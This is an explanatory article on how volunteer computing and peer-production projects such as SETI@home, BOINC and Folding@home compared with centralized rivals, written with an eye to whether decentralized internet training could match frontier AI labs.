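# Volunteer and distributed projects against centralized rivals: the track record and what it implies for frontier AI

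## What does it mean for a volunteer project to match a centralized one?

Since the late 1990s, large groups of people with no common employer have built things that companies and laboratories were building at the same time. In 1999, a group at the University of California, Berkeley launched SETI@home, which divided a search for extraterrestrial radio signals among volunteers' home computers. This is volunteer computing: scientific computing on devices that members of the public own and lend without pay. Folding@home, which simulates how protein molecules fold, works the same way. Other projects depend more on people's work than on their hardware. Programmers around the world write the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and volunteers write Wikipedia. This is usually called peer production, in which many people create a shared good through contributions they choose themselves.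 Later efforts moved into AI. Volunteers trained the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and more than a thousand researchers cooperated on BLOOM, a language model released in 2022.

Each of these had a centralized rival, meaning a company, laboratory or institution that pursued the same goal with staff and machines it controlled. Their results against these rivals bear on the open question of whether people who pool computers over the internet could build AI models as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The results are hard to interpret without first establishing what the contributors put in and what counts as a match.

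### What contributors pool

SETI@home and Folding@home pool volunteers' computers. The owner of a device installs a program that downloads jobs from a science project's server, runs them and uploads the results (Anderson 2018, *BOINC*). Most such projects use BOINC, software written by a Berkeley team that David Anderson led. Twice as many similar computers do about twice the work, so long as the work divides neatly. The owner needs no skill and hardly has to pay attention after the installation. The drawback is that the owner can lose interest or switch the machine off at any moment.

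Volunteer labour doesn't simply add up. Linux and Wikipedia depend on people who have relevant knowledge and choose what to work on. A thousand newcomers may bring a thousand improvements, or they may mostly create reviewing work for experienced contributors.

A project can also rely on money, or on computing that an institution donates in a block. In the main case, BLOOM, researchers pooled their work but trained the model on highly centralized hardware, using a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. BLOOM is therefore good evidence on whether a loose collaboration can organize itself and find a generous donor, but almost none on whether scattered computers can train a model together.

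| Project | What contributors pooled | Who coordinated | Centralized rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | Machines | A research group at Berkeley | Supercomputers and special-purpose signal analysers at radio telescopes |
| Folding@home | Machines | A university research group, at first at Stanford | Supercomputer centres; later Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |
| Leela Chess Zero | Machines, plus some programming | A small group of volunteer developers | DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero |
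| Linux | Labour | Linus Torvalds and a hierarchy of maintainers | Commercial Unix systems and Microsoft Windows |
| Wikipedia | Labour | Volunteer editors, on servers that the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs | Encyclopaedia Britannica and Microsoft's Encarta |
| BLOOM | Labour and a grant of supercomputer time | BigScience, a collaboration that the company Hugging Face organized | OpenAI's GPT-3 |

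The table simplifies. Wikipedia also needs donations to pay for its servers, and every machine-pooling project needs a few capable programmers.

### Four yardsticks

Raw scale is the amount of people or computing that a project can bring to bear. For labour, this means the number of contributors, articles or lines of code. Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. By Anderson's figures, a new consumer computer in 2018, including its graphics chip, could reach a peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

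Raw computing power tends to overstate what volunteer projects can do. Some send each job to two machines to catch wrong answers, which halves their useful output unless they work out which machines they can trust. FLOP counts are also not always comparable, because scientific programs mostly use 32- or 64-bit numbers, while AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn against applying Folding@home's FLOP/s count directly to AI, because the two kinds of work put such different demands on a machine.

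Quality is how good the result is for somebody who doesn't care who made it. The test depends on the field, such as match results for a chess program, error counts for an encyclopedia, or benchmark scores for a language model. A larger project doesn't always produce a better result, since a rival with a better method may need far less arithmetic to answer the same question.

Time lag is the interval between the day the rival reaches a given level and the day the project reaches it. One has to say which level, because a project may fully match a milestone that its rival passed three years ago and has since far exceeded.

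The last measure is cost to the organizer, which in volunteer computing excludes the devices, electricity and internet access that volunteers pay for. Anderson was unsure whether volunteer computing uses more or less energy overall than a data centre would. Data-centre chips do more work per watt, but data centres also need cooling, and in a cold climate a home computer's waste heat helps to warm the house.

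Anderson's own comparison shows a volunteer project beating a centralized rival on cost but losing on predictability. A typical BOINC project cost its research group about $100,000 a year, for a few servers and a part-time administrator, and the larger projects averaged about one petaFLOP/s. He calculated that renting that speed from Amazon's cloud would take 20,000 machines at $0.24 an hour each, or $42 million a year, which is 420 times as much. (That multiple is surely out of date, because it assumes machines that managed 50 billion FLOP/s each, and a single modern AI chip is hundreds of times faster.) A scientist who rents machines knows roughly when a job will finish, but one who relies on volunteers doesn't, because the laptop that holds the job may be shut in a bag. That uncertainty hardly matters for a million small jobs due sometime this year, but it could be ruinous for a chain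 of a thousand steps in which each step needs the answer to the one before.

### Independent and tightly coupled tasks

Some computations can be split into independent pieces. For example, a project can cut a radio recording into short stretches, and a computer can search each one without data from the others. Searching one stretch is a work unit, a piece of computation small enough for one volunteer's machine to finish alone. If a machine drops out, the server sends the same unit to another. Self-play, in which a game program learns from games against itself, also has a large independent part, since different computers can play separate games without communicating.

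Other computations are tightly coupled. To simulate the weather, a program divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how they all change over a few minutes at a time. At every step, it needs the latest values from a cell's neighbours to update that cell. If the cells are on different computers, those computers must exchange data constantly, and all of them wait for the slowest. Supercomputer builders spend heavily on the wiring between processors for this reason.

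Whether a volunteer computing project can match a centralized one depends on the ratio of communication to computing. Anderson judged volunteer computing well suited to large streams of separate jobs that need to be completed at a high rate, and less suited to work with an extremely high ratio or extreme memory needs. Something similar is true of labour. Two people can write encyclopedia articles about moss and Mozart without consulting each other, but two changes to the same part of an operating system have to fit together.

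### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word (a token). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. An open-weight model is one whose finished parameters anyone can download, whoever trained it.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage. The computer runs the model on a batch of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that came next. It then works backwards through the formula to find which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and the list of these changes is the gradient. The computer adjusts every parameter slightly to match and moves on to the next batch. A long run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

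No single chip could do this in a reasonable time for a large model, so developers divide the work among many GPUs, the graphics processors that perform most AI arithmetic. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The groups then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. This exchange happens after every batch, and each gradient is as large as the model. Pretraining is therefore a tightly coupled task, and home internet connections are far too slow for it unless the developer changes the method.

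Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model produces many attempts at a problem, such as worked solutions in mathematics, and a program scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. The computer then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This adjustment is coupled in the same way as pretraining, but a thousand machines can each write a solution alone, much as volunteers' computers can play separate games of chess. Both stages matter to current models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, lists them among the efforts behind it.

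### The size of a frontier run

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model. For pretraining, a rule of thumb gives it from the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for every token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward step that finds the gradient takes about four more. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same total. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development and produces most public estimates of this sort.

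A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given date. Capability is hard to rank, so Epoch AI has used training compute as a proxy, counting a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. This proxy usually works, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it was getting more out of the stages after pretraining.

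Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so these figures are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI puts the growth in frontier language models' training compute at roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest run in its summary of findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which GPT-6 Astra has since passed. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives nearly 10^27 for Astra, compared with 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 1.8 × 10^19 for the first GPT in 2018. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

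So 10^27 FLOP is a fair round number for late 2026, though possibly a low one. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and fivefold yearly growth from there would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by the time of Astra's release. Perhaps growth has slowed, Grok 4 was ahead of the trend, or someone has done a larger run without disclosing it.

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, one of the largest data centres of late 2025, could train at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that reach 30% of their peak speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 39 days. A volunteer project averaging one petaFLOP/s would need about 32,000 years, assuming its machines could do the work at all.

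The growth rate also lets us express a gap in scale as a lag in time. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a project with a twenty-fifth of it is two years behind in compute, and one with a hundredth is nearly three. The lag in reaching a fixed level of quality can be shorter, because better chips and training methods let a later model do more with the same FLOP.

Training compute leaves out much of what a centralized rival spends. Epoch AI counts only the final run that produces the model, not the experiments before it. It put OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Even if a volunteer network matched the final run, it would still lack what the companies learned from those experiments, except for what they had published.

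### One owner or many

Training across many places can mean two quite different things. In the first, a single company links its own data centres, mostly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI gives the example of a run that needs 10 gigawatts, which is very hard to obtain at one site but more manageable as ten blocks of one gigawatt each. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. The company owns or rents all the machines, can connect them with dedicated optical fibre, and can give orders to everyone involved.

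The other is decentralized training, in which machines with different owners train one model together over the ordinary internet. Each participant's machine or group of machines is a node. INTELLECT-1, for example, had nodes on different continents. From here on, "decentralized" has only this meaning, so a company that spreads a run over its own sites counts as a centralized rival however far apart the sites are.

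Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training more strictly, as training without any central coordinating entity, but noted in 2025 that no system had fully achieved this. Usually some organization still writes the software, assigns the work or runs the server through which the nodes synchronize. Openness is separate from coordination. A network is permissionless if anyone who meets the technical requirements can join without an organizer's approval, but a decentralized run may admit only invited partners.

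The difference in ownership matters to governments because proposals to monitor AI training generally assume that it happens in a few large, visible facilities with an identifiable owner. It matters less for engineering, because a method that lets strangers train a model together over slow connections will often also help a company link its own distant sites. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any such advance quickly if it beats what they already have.

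## How much computing did SETI@home and BOINC gather, and what did it achieve?

Searching radio recordings for alien transmissions is a close to ideal job for volunteers' computers. David Gedye, a former Berkeley graduate student, had the idea in early 1995 (Anderson, 2022, *A brief history of BOINC*), and the project opened to the public in May 1999. The founders weren't sure enough people would join to make it worthwhile. Their calculations assumed 50,000 volunteers, Anderson recalls in heise online's *SETI@home publishes results from 21 years of distributed computing*, but about 200,000 signed up within days and 2 million within a year. *SETI@home* (Korpela, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about one million active participants, so the 2 million probably includes many who had already stopped.

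### From the telescope to the home computer

Most of the recordings came from the 305-metre dish at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. Other astronomers pointed the dish for their own research while SETI@home's recorder copied a 2.5 MHz band of the incoming signal, centred on 1.42 GHz. Hydrogen gas emits radio waves at that frequency, and the team reasoned that astronomers anywhere in the galaxy would probably be listening there. The team shipped the full disks to Berkeley.

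At Berkeley, a program divided the slice into 256 narrower bands and cut each band into 107-second work units. A point in the sky typically took about 13 seconds to drift through the telescope's view, so the team overlapped neighbouring units by about 20 seconds to fit each crossing entirely within at least one unit. From 2006, a new receiver supplied 14 data streams at once, so 107 seconds of observing produced 3,584 work units.

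The home computer then searched its unit for signals concentrated near a single frequency, which no known natural source produces in that band. The search sorted the data into frequency channels. A narrower channel lets in less background noise, so a faint transmission stands out better, but the transmission can also drift out of it sooner. The Earth's rotation alone can shift a signal at this frequency by 0.16 Hz every second, enough to carry it out of a 1 Hz channel in about six seconds. Astronomers can correct for the Earth's motion, but they don't know how the transmitter's planet is moving.

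The program tested possible drift rates one by one, as many as 123,000 per work unit. For each rate, it corrected the data for the drift, sorted the result into channels of various widths from 1,221 Hz down to 0.075 Hz, and searched them for five patterns, including a single spike of power, regularly spaced pulses, and the smooth rise and fall that a fixed source makes as the telescope sweeps past it. It then sent back a short list of detections. It stopped early if it reached 30, because that many nearly always meant interference from a transmitter on Earth.

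A work unit held about a million samples, which took up a quarter of a megabyte in the project's original format and half a megabyte in the later one. A 1999 modem could download the smaller version in under a minute. The median unit took about two hours to process on an ordinary Windows processor. The volunteers' machines never had to exchange data with one another, unlike the GPUs in a pretraining run.

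### What the volunteers' computing bought

Most rival searches used special-purpose processors at the telescope to analyse the signal almost as it arrived. These searches could cover far more frequencies because they didn't have to send raw data through home internet connections. Korpela and colleagues compare several of these searches.

| Search | Sky covered (square degrees) | Frequencies covered (MHz) | Faintest detectable signal (10^-26 watts per square metre) |
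|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home | 12,000 | 2.5 | 14 |
| SERENDIP VI | 12,000 | 280 | 110 |
| Breakthrough Listen | 11 | 800 | 46 |
| Phoenix | 0.3 | 1,250 | 16 |

SERENDIP VI is the closest comparison, because it used the same receiver on the same dish. SETI@home could detect signals about eight times fainter, but searched less than 1% of SERENDIP VI's frequency range. Phoenix almost matched SETI@home's sensitivity by aiming at chosen stars, but it covered only a forty-thousandth as much sky. Which search had the best chance depends on where a civilization would transmit, which nobody knows. SETI@home could have detected a transmitter as strong as Arecibo's planetary radar from roughly 360 light-years away.

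The eightfold advantage is a best case, though. Anderson, Korpela and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, a companion paper with the same main title, estimated how strong a signal had to be to survive the whole analysis. They mixed the traces of 3,000 artificial transmissions into the real data and looked for the strength above which at least 80% ended up among the top candidates. For the narrowest signals, that was 28 to 40 on the table's scale, and the project reached it in only about 2% of the sky. For signals around 1 Hz wide, it was 350 to 650, over half the sky. To detect the narrowest signals, the dish has to stay on one spot for about 13 seconds, and it was usually moving too fast. The volunteers' computers were therefore doing very fine analysis of recordings that mostly couldn't support it. The team calls telescope pointing perhaps the project's most important lesson.

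### How BOINC handles unreliable machines

The first SETI@home program combined the scientific analysis with the code that fetched and returned jobs, so volunteers had to install a new version whenever the analysis changed. Anderson separated the two and made the job-handling part a general platform, BOINC. The first project to use it started in 2004, and SETI@home moved over in 2005. By Anderson's recollection, the number of volunteers fell from about 600,000 to 300,000 in the move, because people disliked the change and found BOINC complicated.

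A BOINC server may receive wrong answers because a processor overheated or an owner faked a result to collect points. BOINC's main defence is replication, in which the server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they don't, it sends the job to a third. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so SETI@home treated two frequencies as equal if they were within 0.1 Hz. A fixed tolerance doesn't work for simulations of molecules, in which tiny rounding differences can grow until two correct runs look nothing alike. For those, the server can send every copy of a job to computers of the same type, which should produce identical output.

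To avoid checking every job this way, the server can use adaptive replication, which counts how many results in a row each machine has got right. Once a machine passes a threshold, the server double-checks only some of its jobs, chosen at random, and fewer as the streak grows. In SETI@home, a failed check sent the machine back to full checking. Adaptive replication cut the share of computing used for verification from half to a few percent.

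Some machines never return a result. Each job has a deadline, typically a few weeks for work that isn't urgent, and when it passes the server assumes the job is lost and issues another copy. This works as long as nothing else is waiting for the result. Anderson acknowledged that, as of 2018, BOINC had no direct support for jobs that depend on one another, or for finishing a job as fast as possible. Jaspal Subhlok's group at the University of Houston tried to run tightly coupled programs on volunteers' machines. Their system, Volpex, led to a doctoral thesis and a few papers, but nobody used it for real work.

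BOINC also awards credit, a score based on the estimated FLOP in a volunteer's verified results. Credit was surprisingly important to volunteers, who formed teams, competed on leader boards, and in some cases bought machines with several GPUs just to run SETI@home. Some rewrote the analysis program to run faster or on GPUs, and the SETI@home team adopted many of their versions. In Korpela and colleagues' breakdown for Windows machines, GPU versions did about 86% of the computing.

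### How much it added up to

Between 2006 and 2020, the number of computers active in SETI@home fell from 350,000 to 140,000, while their combined speed rose from about 100 to 600 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). The average machine became about 15 times faster, mostly because of GPUs, which more than offset the loss of volunteers.

Korpela and colleagues put the lifetime total at roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is hard to reconcile with the speeds they report, since 600 teraFLOP/s sustained for all 14 years would give only 2.6 × 10^23. The speed may have been higher for part of that time, or the total may be too high. In either case the total is a few times 10^23, and even 6 × 10^23 is about a thirty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-4's training.

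BOINC as a whole was much bigger than SETI@home. In 2018 it had about 700,000 active devices with 560,000 GPUs, and Anderson gave their average throughput as 93 petaFLOP/s. I would treat that as an upper figure, since BOINC measures throughput in credit, which for many programs starts from a processor's peak speed. Folding@home, which runs on its own software, had far higher throughput for a while in 2020.

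About 50 projects on subjects from climate to gravitational waves have used BOINC, and Anderson credits it with contributing to more than 1,000 research papers.

Both figures in his comparison with the commercial cloud, $100,000 a year against $42 million, need adjusting. The cloud price came from a 2010 study and was eight years old when he used it. If a rented AI chip today sustains 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 400 times the speed of the machines in that study, and costs $3 an hour, fifty of them would supply a petaFLOP/s for about $1.3 million a year. That makes the volunteers 13 times cheaper instead of 420. The $100,000 also understates the full cost, because SETI@home ended up with about 20 servers, and Anderson and two other programmers developed BOINC for some 15 years, largely on grants from the US National Science Foundation.

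Several companies tried to sell cheap computing time on volunteers' machines, but Anderson says they generally found that buyers wouldn't put private data on strangers' computers.

### Twelve billion detections and too few experts

By 2020, when SETI@home stopped sending out work, the volunteers' machines had returned about 12 billion detections, almost all of them noise or interference. A real transmitter should show up repeatedly at the same place in the sky and at a consistent frequency, so the next step was to compare detections across 14 years of observations. Anderson told heise online that until about 2016 the team had no idea how to do this.

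The team ran this second stage on Atlas, a computing cluster at the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Hanover, rather than on volunteers' computers. Their software removed likely interference and assembled the remaining detections into about 20 million groups, ranked by how unlikely each was to be chance. Experts managed to examine about 1,000 of these groups and judged roughly 200 worth a second look. Another million volunteers would have added more detections to examine but would not have sped up the experts' review.

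Telescope time was even scarcer. Arecibo collapsed in December 2020, and Anderson and colleagues say that only FAST, a 500-metre dish in China, is sensitive enough to check the candidates. They obtained 23 hours there, enough for 92 candidates at about 15 minutes each. They began observing in September 2022 and had covered 80 when they described the work in August 2025. They reported no confirmed signal, and no results from these observations seem to have appeared since. Space Daily's *For 21 years, millions of volunteers let UC Berkeley use their home* (2026), from late August, still describes about 100 targets as awaiting follow-up.

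A different FAST search, easily confused with this one, made news in November 2026. A team led by Chinese scientists searched existing FAST data on 33 planetary systems and found a narrow, drifting signal from the direction of a red dwarf star 238 light-years away. According to IT之家's *中国天眼FAST数据中发现疑似“人造特征”信号，论文作者更倾向于干扰而非外星文明* (2026), the researchers think interference is more likely than an alien source, partly because similar signals appeared when the telescope pointed at three other stars. Their bottleneck, like SETI@home's, was reducing masses of ambiguous data to a list short enough for experts to inspect. *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations* (2026) presents machine-learning software for that step.

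### Why the volunteers left

The surviving counts mix people with machines, and one project with the whole platform, but they point the same way.

| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | About 1 million active SETI@home participants | Korpela and colleagues |
| 2006 | 350,000 SETI@home computers | Korpela and colleagues |
| 2016 | 300,000 BOINC users | Anderson |
| 2018 | 200,000 BOINC volunteers with 700,000 devices | Anderson |
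| 2020 | 140,000 SETI@home computers | Korpela and colleagues |
| 2022–2026 | 60,000 BOINC computers | Anderson |

The last figure is imprecise. Anderson gives it without a date in an essay written in January 2022 and last updated in April 2026, and he admits that he kept no records. He also says the decline began in about 2007, but if the 2018 count is right, most of the machines disappeared after 2018. The end of SETI@home could explain at most about a fifth of the loss.

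Anderson first blames a lack of publicity. SETI@home grew during a year of spontaneous worldwide news coverage, which BOINC never had. Participation rose briefly during the pandemic, which fits this explanation. But Intel, Samsung and the phone maker HTC each promoted their own version of BOINC, and none of these campaigns brought a significant lasting increase. Publicity seems to attract people who later leave, so a project would need it continually.

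His second explanation is the way he organized BOINC. Every project had to run its own server and find its own volunteers, with no guarantee of getting any, so few scientists took the risk. He tried to fix this in 2017 with Science United, a service in which volunteers choose a field of research and the software assigns their computers to projects. The decline continued, which counts somewhat against his explanation, although existing projects showed little interest in the new service and few people have probably heard of it.

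Cheap cloud computing probably also gave scientists less reason to start projects, but it doesn't explain why people already running BOINC stopped. Electricity use is a more likely reason. Anderson mentions higher bills, hot machines, noisy fans and worries about security, and the shift to GPUs presumably made the first three worse. The spread of phones can't have helped either, since BOINC computes on a phone only when it is plugged in and fully charged, and Apple's rules keep it off iPhones. Android devices did 0.4% of SETI@home's computing.

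Folding@home is a useful check on all of these explanations. Its volunteers also pay for electricity and have also moved to laptops and phones, yet Anderson describes it as holding steady while BOINC shrinks. If he is right, running costs and changing devices can't fully explain BOINC's decline, and something about BOINC itself drove people away or failed to replace them. Anderson concludes that his team should have worked out what Folding@home was doing right and copied it.

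## Did Folding@home outdo supercomputers, and where does AlphaFold leave it?

Folding@home's problem at first seems poorly suited to volunteers' computers. The project calculates how protein molecules move, and a computer can't work out where an atom will go next until it knows where the atom is now. SETI@home, by contrast, could search its existing recordings in any order.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a characteristic shape and then keeps moving. Parts of it swing, and pockets in its surface open and close. These movements affect what the protein does in the body and where a drug could attach to it. Vijay Pande's group at Stanford launched Folding@home in October 2000 to study how proteins fold, but the project has since shifted towards how they move once folded. Gregory Bowman, a former student of Pande's, has run it since 2018.

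### From short simulations to long movements

The standard method is molecular dynamics. The program starts with the position and velocity of every atom in the protein and the water around it. It calculates the force on each atom, moves them all for a tiny interval, and repeats. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) used steps of 4 femtoseconds (4 × 10^-15 seconds). With steps of that length, simulating a protein that takes a millisecond to fold requires 250 billion steps, one after another.

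One solution is a faster machine. According to *Bridging Molecular Docking to Molecular Dynamics in Exploring Ligand-Protein Recognition Process*, David Shaw's research group designed Anton, a supercomputer specialized for molecular dynamics, and used it to simulate a millisecond of a protein's motion in a single run.

Pande's group looked for a way around the long sequence instead. Voelz, Pande and Bowman (2023), in *Folding@home*, describe the original algorithm. It assumed that a protein has only two states, unfolded and folded, with one large energy barrier between them. An unfolded protein jiggles about until a chance movement takes it over the barrier, and it's no closer to crossing after a long wait than after a short one. So a thousand copies that each wait a short time are about as likely to produce a crossing as one copy that waits a thousand times as long. If the protein folds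 at a rate k, then M separate simulations of a short length t should produce

number of foldings ≈ M × k × t

Suppose a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, and volunteers run 1,000 simulations of 0.1 microseconds each. Each simulation has about a 1% chance of showing the protein fold, so about ten will. Ten foldings in 100 microseconds of total simulation give an estimated rate of one per 10 microseconds, although no single computer simulated more than 0.1 microseconds. Pande's group called this "ensemble dynamics" in *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009). An early test on a small artificial protein, BBA5, predicted a folding rate that agreed well with laboratory measurements.

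The shortcut works less well if the protein has to cross two barriers in a row, because each simulation then needs enough time to cross both. Michael Shirts and Pande calculated in 2001 that the speed-up falls short of M unless one barrier is much slower to cross than the other. This problem turned out to be common, as even simple proteins had intermediate shapes that lasted far longer than one simulation.

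From 2004, the group dealt with this by building Markov state models. Researchers sort all the shapes that appear in the simulations into states, which are groups of similar shapes where the protein tends to linger. They then count how often a simulation in state A is in state B a fixed interval later. Dividing each count by the total for its starting state gives a table of probabilities, T. If p is a list of the chances of finding the protein in each state, then after n intervals

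p(later) = p(start) × T^n

No single simulation has to cover the whole folding process. One volunteer's computer may simulate the protein going from A to B, and another, starting from B, may simulate it reaching C. The model then gives the probability of getting from A to C and the time it takes. In 2010, Voelz, Bowman and Pande's group used this method on NTL9, a 39-unit protein. The protein folded from start to finish in only a few of their simulations, but the model predicted a folding time of about a millisecond, close to the laboratory value.

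Unlike Anton's single long simulations, this method assumes that the next hop depends only on the current state and not on how the protein got there. The assumption is false if the states are too crude. Researchers can check it by rebuilding the model with longer intervals and seeing whether the predicted time stops changing, which it did for NTL9 beyond about 10 nanoseconds.

A volunteer's machine contacts the server only at the start and end of a work unit, which takes between tens of minutes and a few days. One unit often starts where another ended, so a slow machine can delay the units that follow. This gives Folding@home more reason to hurry than SETI@home, which could wait weeks for a second computer's answer. Folding@home gives bonus points for quick returns and, according to LIMSWiki, a wiki about laboratory software, normally has each unit processed only once.

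### The exaFLOP claim

Folding@home had about 30,000 active devices in early 2020. After it began simulating the proteins of the new coronavirus, that number grew to more than a million in under three months. The project announced a speed of 470 petaFLOP/s on 20 March and about 1.5 exaFLOP/s on 25 March, which by its own account made it the first exascale computer. By 12 April it had reached 2.43 exaFLOP/s, which @Alvy (2020), in *Folding@Home alcanza una potencia de cálculo de 2,4 exaFLOPS*, compared with the fastest supercomputer, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Summit had scored 148.6 petaFLOP/s in the official ranking, so on these numbers Folding@home was about 10 times as fast on 25 March and 16 times as fast on 12 April.

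The comparison with supercomputers is much too generous to Folding@home. Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, reproduced the project's table for 25 March, which gives totals of 0.77 exaFLOP/s "native" and 1.55 exaFLOP/s "x86", the headline figure. The native total counts the operations the GPUs performed. The x86 total counts the operations ordinary x86 processors would have needed to get the same answers, and it is higher because a GPU can perform some mathematical functions with one built-in instruction where an x86 processor would need several.

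Both totals also include every device that had returned a work unit in the past 50 days. A participant in the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)* pointed out that some of those machines had since left and others ran for only part of the day. Zimmerman and colleagues later made a more careful estimate by counting only devices active during a three-day window, about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores, and multiplying each count by an assumed speed. This gave a peak of 1.01 exaFLOP/s, still in x86 terms. At the native speed they give for a GPU, 1.67 teraFLOP/s, the same machines come to about 0.5 exaFLOP/s.

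The 470 petaFLOP/s milestone has another problem. In the forum thread *F@H OS Stats*, a volunteer noted that the project had changed the format of its statistics page overnight and that the total had gone from 47,344 to 473,938 teraFLOP/s. The project's computing power can't have grown tenfold in a night, so at least some of the jump must have come from a different or more up-to-date way of counting.

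Supercomputer rankings use a different test, in which the machine has to solve one enormous set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic while its processors exchange data throughout. Folding@home mostly uses 32-bit arithmetic and never needs its machines to work together on one calculation. Summit scores much higher when the test allows lower precision, and NVIDIA's *Folding@Home Crowdsources GPU-accelerated exaFLOP Supercomputer for COVID-19 Research* gives its result on one such benchmark as 445 petaFLOP/s.

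| System | How measured | exaFLOP/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home, 25 March 2020 | Devices active in 50 days, x86-equivalent | 1.55 | Shilov |
| Folding@home, 25 March 2020 | Devices active in 50 days, native | 0.77 | Shilov |
| Folding@home, 2020 peak | Devices active in three days, x86-equivalent | 1.01 | Zimmerman and colleagues |
| Folding@home, 2020 peak | Devices active in three days, native | About 0.5 | Calculated from Zimmerman and colleagues |
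| Summit | Ranking benchmark, 64-bit | 0.15 | Shilov |
| Summit | Benchmark that allows lower precision | 0.45 | NVIDIA |

Folding@home probably still had more capacity for its own kind of work. Summit contained 27,648 GPUs, a tenth as many as the volunteers had. The 0.5 exaFLOP/s estimate also assumes slow GPUs. Zimmerman and colleagues allowed each one a third of the speed of a GTX 980, a graphics card from 2014. Summit's peak in 32-bit arithmetic was about 0.4 exaFLOP/s, and real simulations would have run well below that. Folding@home likely had a few times Summit's capacity, but probably not ten times.

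Capacity also isn't the same as work done. Voelz and colleagues recall that the project's servers struggled under the load until technology companies helped expand them in the cloud. A volunteer in the *FAH Stats* thread complained of "WU starvation", meaning computers were waiting for work units. A machine that returned one unit and then sat idle for a week still counted towards the total.

Folding@home also couldn't run some simulations at any speed, because each volunteer's machine had to hold the whole simulated system in its own memory. The largest system in Zimmerman and colleagues' list had about 453,000 atoms. *AI-Driven Multiscale Simulations Illuminate Mechanisms of SARS-CoV-2 Spike Dynamics* describes a simulation of a whole virus, with 305 million atoms, that used conventional supercomputing.

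Folding@home had also nominally outpaced the top supercomputer before the pandemic. In September 2007 it passed one native petaFLOP/s, largely thanks to PlayStation 3 consoles, when the fastest supercomputer ran at 0.28. Supercomputers caught up in 2011. The volunteers' pandemic peak lasted weeks, and supercomputers later caught up again with Frontier, the first conventional exascale machine, which *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* puts at a speed of 1.19 exaFLOP/s that supercomputers have since kept.

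Volunteers paid for most of this, including the electricity, through their household bills. If each of the 280,000 GPUs drew 150 watts, together they used 42 megawatts, about four times as much as Summit. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is about $150,000 a day.

### What the simulations produced

The coronavirus simulations covered a total of 0.1 seconds of molecular motion across more than 30 proteins and protein complexes. A typical published dataset at the time covered a few microseconds of one protein. The most prominent result concerned the spike, the protein that the virus uses to attach to human cells. The spike spends most of its time closed, which hides the attachment site from the immune system, and has to open before the virus can infect a cell. In the simulations it opened much further than in laboratory images. This explained how an antibody called CR3022 can bind to a part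 of the spike that looked buried in those images.

Zimmerman and colleagues also simulated the spikes of two related viruses. The original SARS virus's spike opened most readily, and that of the mild coronavirus NL63 hardly ever opened. Zimmerman's team proposed that a mostly closed spike hides better but has to grip the human cell more tightly during its rare openings, and that SARS-CoV-2 had struck an effective balance. With only three viruses to compare, this is more a reasonable hypothesis than a finding. The evidence for the opening itself is better, because electron-microscope experiments have since confirmed that the spike opens more widely than researchers expected, according to Folding@home's *Project Timeline*.

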